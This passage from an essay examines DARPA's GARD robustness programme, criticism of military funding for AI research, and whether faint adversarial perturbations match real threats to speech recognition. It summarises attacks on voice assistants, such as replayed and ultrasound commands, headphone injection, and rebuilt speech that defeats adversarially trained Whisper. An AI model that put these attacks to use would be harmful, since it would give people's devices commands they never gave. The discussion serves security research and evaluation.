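Draper told the Open Source Initiative that DARPA might return to the subject after GARD if it saw a critical problem that nobody was addressing. He knew of several smaller projects in universities and government, but believed GARD was the largest.

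DARPA's later programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with military systems, which GARD had excluded. It is uncertain whether speech will have a place in SABER. Armed forces could use recognisers for voice commands or for transcribing radio traffic, but vehicles and sensors are more obvious subjects. Some security money has reached speech research through IARPA, which helped pay for the 2026 study of audio codecs by Prescott and colleagues. That study produced one of the most careful adaptive attacks on a defence for speech.

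### Open research with a military sponsor

Some scholars object to the military's role in academic AI research even when the results are public. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman describe the funding as a form of enlistment. They worry that a funder can draw researchers into its plans through the problems it offers to fund, without asking anyone to work on a weapon.

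Parts of GARD fit this description. DARPA chose the tasks, set numerical targets and decided which subjects were out of scope. The teams had to speak to the programme manager every month, send a technical report every quarter and attend two evaluation meetings a year. This much contact lets a funder influence a project while it is under way, which is harder with an ordinary research grant.

The argument for GARD is based on its openness. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that all of GARD's research was open source and public, and that foreign universities could apply for funding. He argued that restricting the tools to the United States would be pointless, because countries buy software from one another and a weakness in Canadian code could undermine a secure American system.

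DARPA's call for proposals mostly supports him. DARPA expected that teams could meet its goals through fundamental research, whose publication the Defense Department restricts as little as possible, and it did not plan to restrict publication itself. It kept the right to require permission to publish results likely to reveal how military systems perform, but it should rarely have needed to use it, since GARD did not use military systems or datasets. The speech papers likewise used audiobook recordings and recognisers that anyone could download.

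The critics are mainly concerned with who decides what researchers work on, and openness answers only the charge of secrecy. Draper gave a strategic reason for sharing the tools, saying that an open model does well "in the free world" while some other societies prefer central control. GARD's research was public, but it also served a military purpose, and its tools later went to a Pentagon office.

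A recogniser that resists attacks is useful to a deaf person reading captions, whoever paid for it. But attacks on speech recognition, unlike those on stop signs, can protect people. Chiquier and colleagues designed theirs to protect people from devices that listen to their conversations, so the "attacker" is the person being recorded. A defence that removes the protective sound helps the eavesdropper. An intelligence agency might want a recogniser that nobody can confuse for work such as the automatic transcription and translation of Arabic and Mandarin, which DARPA's GALE programme had paid for.

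GARD scores any recovered accuracy as a success, whatever the transcript is for. Asked about dangerous uses of AI, Draper said that GARD was concerned with systems that an opponent could break, and that regulators and policy experts should decide where working systems belong. This is a reasonable division of labour for an engineer, but critics of military funding reject it because somebody has already built the system by the time regulators decide.

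### Whether faint perturbations are the real threat

Another objection applies to both civilian and military funders. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that research on very small perturbations misses what attackers do. Researchers made the rule that every change must be too faint to notice, but attackers use the easiest method that gets the result they want.

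Someone who wants a phone to call a number can play an ordinary recording of the command while the owner is out of the room. Vaidya and colleagues tried unaltered commands as a baseline, and all of them worked. They also describe earlier attacks in which a malicious Android app with no special permissions spoke commands to the phone, and in which a transmitter about two metres away sent commands in through plugged-in headphones. A practical problem for their own attack was that the assistant answers aloud, so they suggested playing noise to cover the reply.

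Zhang and colleagues used inaudible ultrasound to make an iPhone start a video call and to interfere with an Audi's navigation system. The SNR of a perturbation is irrelevant to attacks like these. Draper's real-world example, the attack on malware detection, also fits the objection, because malicious software still has to run after the attacker changes it but doesn't have to look the same to a person.

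Some attackers do need the audio to sound normal, such as someone who wants viewers, but not an automatic filter, to understand a video. Faint perturbations are also easier to study, because the correct transcript stays the same and any new error is clearly the recogniser's. With harsher sounds, researchers have to test what people hear, and the results can be surprising: listeners understood the mangled "Call 911" better than the normal version.

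An attacker who is free to use louder perturbations can still choose faint ones, so a recogniser must resist faint perturbations to be secure. That resistance is far from sufficient, because the adversarially trained Whisper models in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* withstood PGD well but failed when the attacker rebuilt the speech instead of adding a small signal to it.

DARPA accepted much of the objection in advance. In its call, it criticised tests of robustness for often using "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security" and said that attacks "often unrealistically assume unbounded resources". It asked for realistic scenarios and more attention to physical attacks and to attackers who have no access to the model. Yet in nearly all the DARPA-funded papers on transcription, attackers still alter digital files, usually with full access to the recogniser and a limit on the size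 of the change.

A test closer to the programme's stated aim would give the attacker a task, such as getting a smart speaker to unlock a door or getting a banned speech past a filter. The attacker could use any sound, within a fixed limit of money and time, and the researchers would count how often the task succeeded and how often a person nearby noticed. Such a test would be slower and harder to repeat than running PGD on 100 audiobook recordings, which is probably one reason so few teams have tried anything like it.
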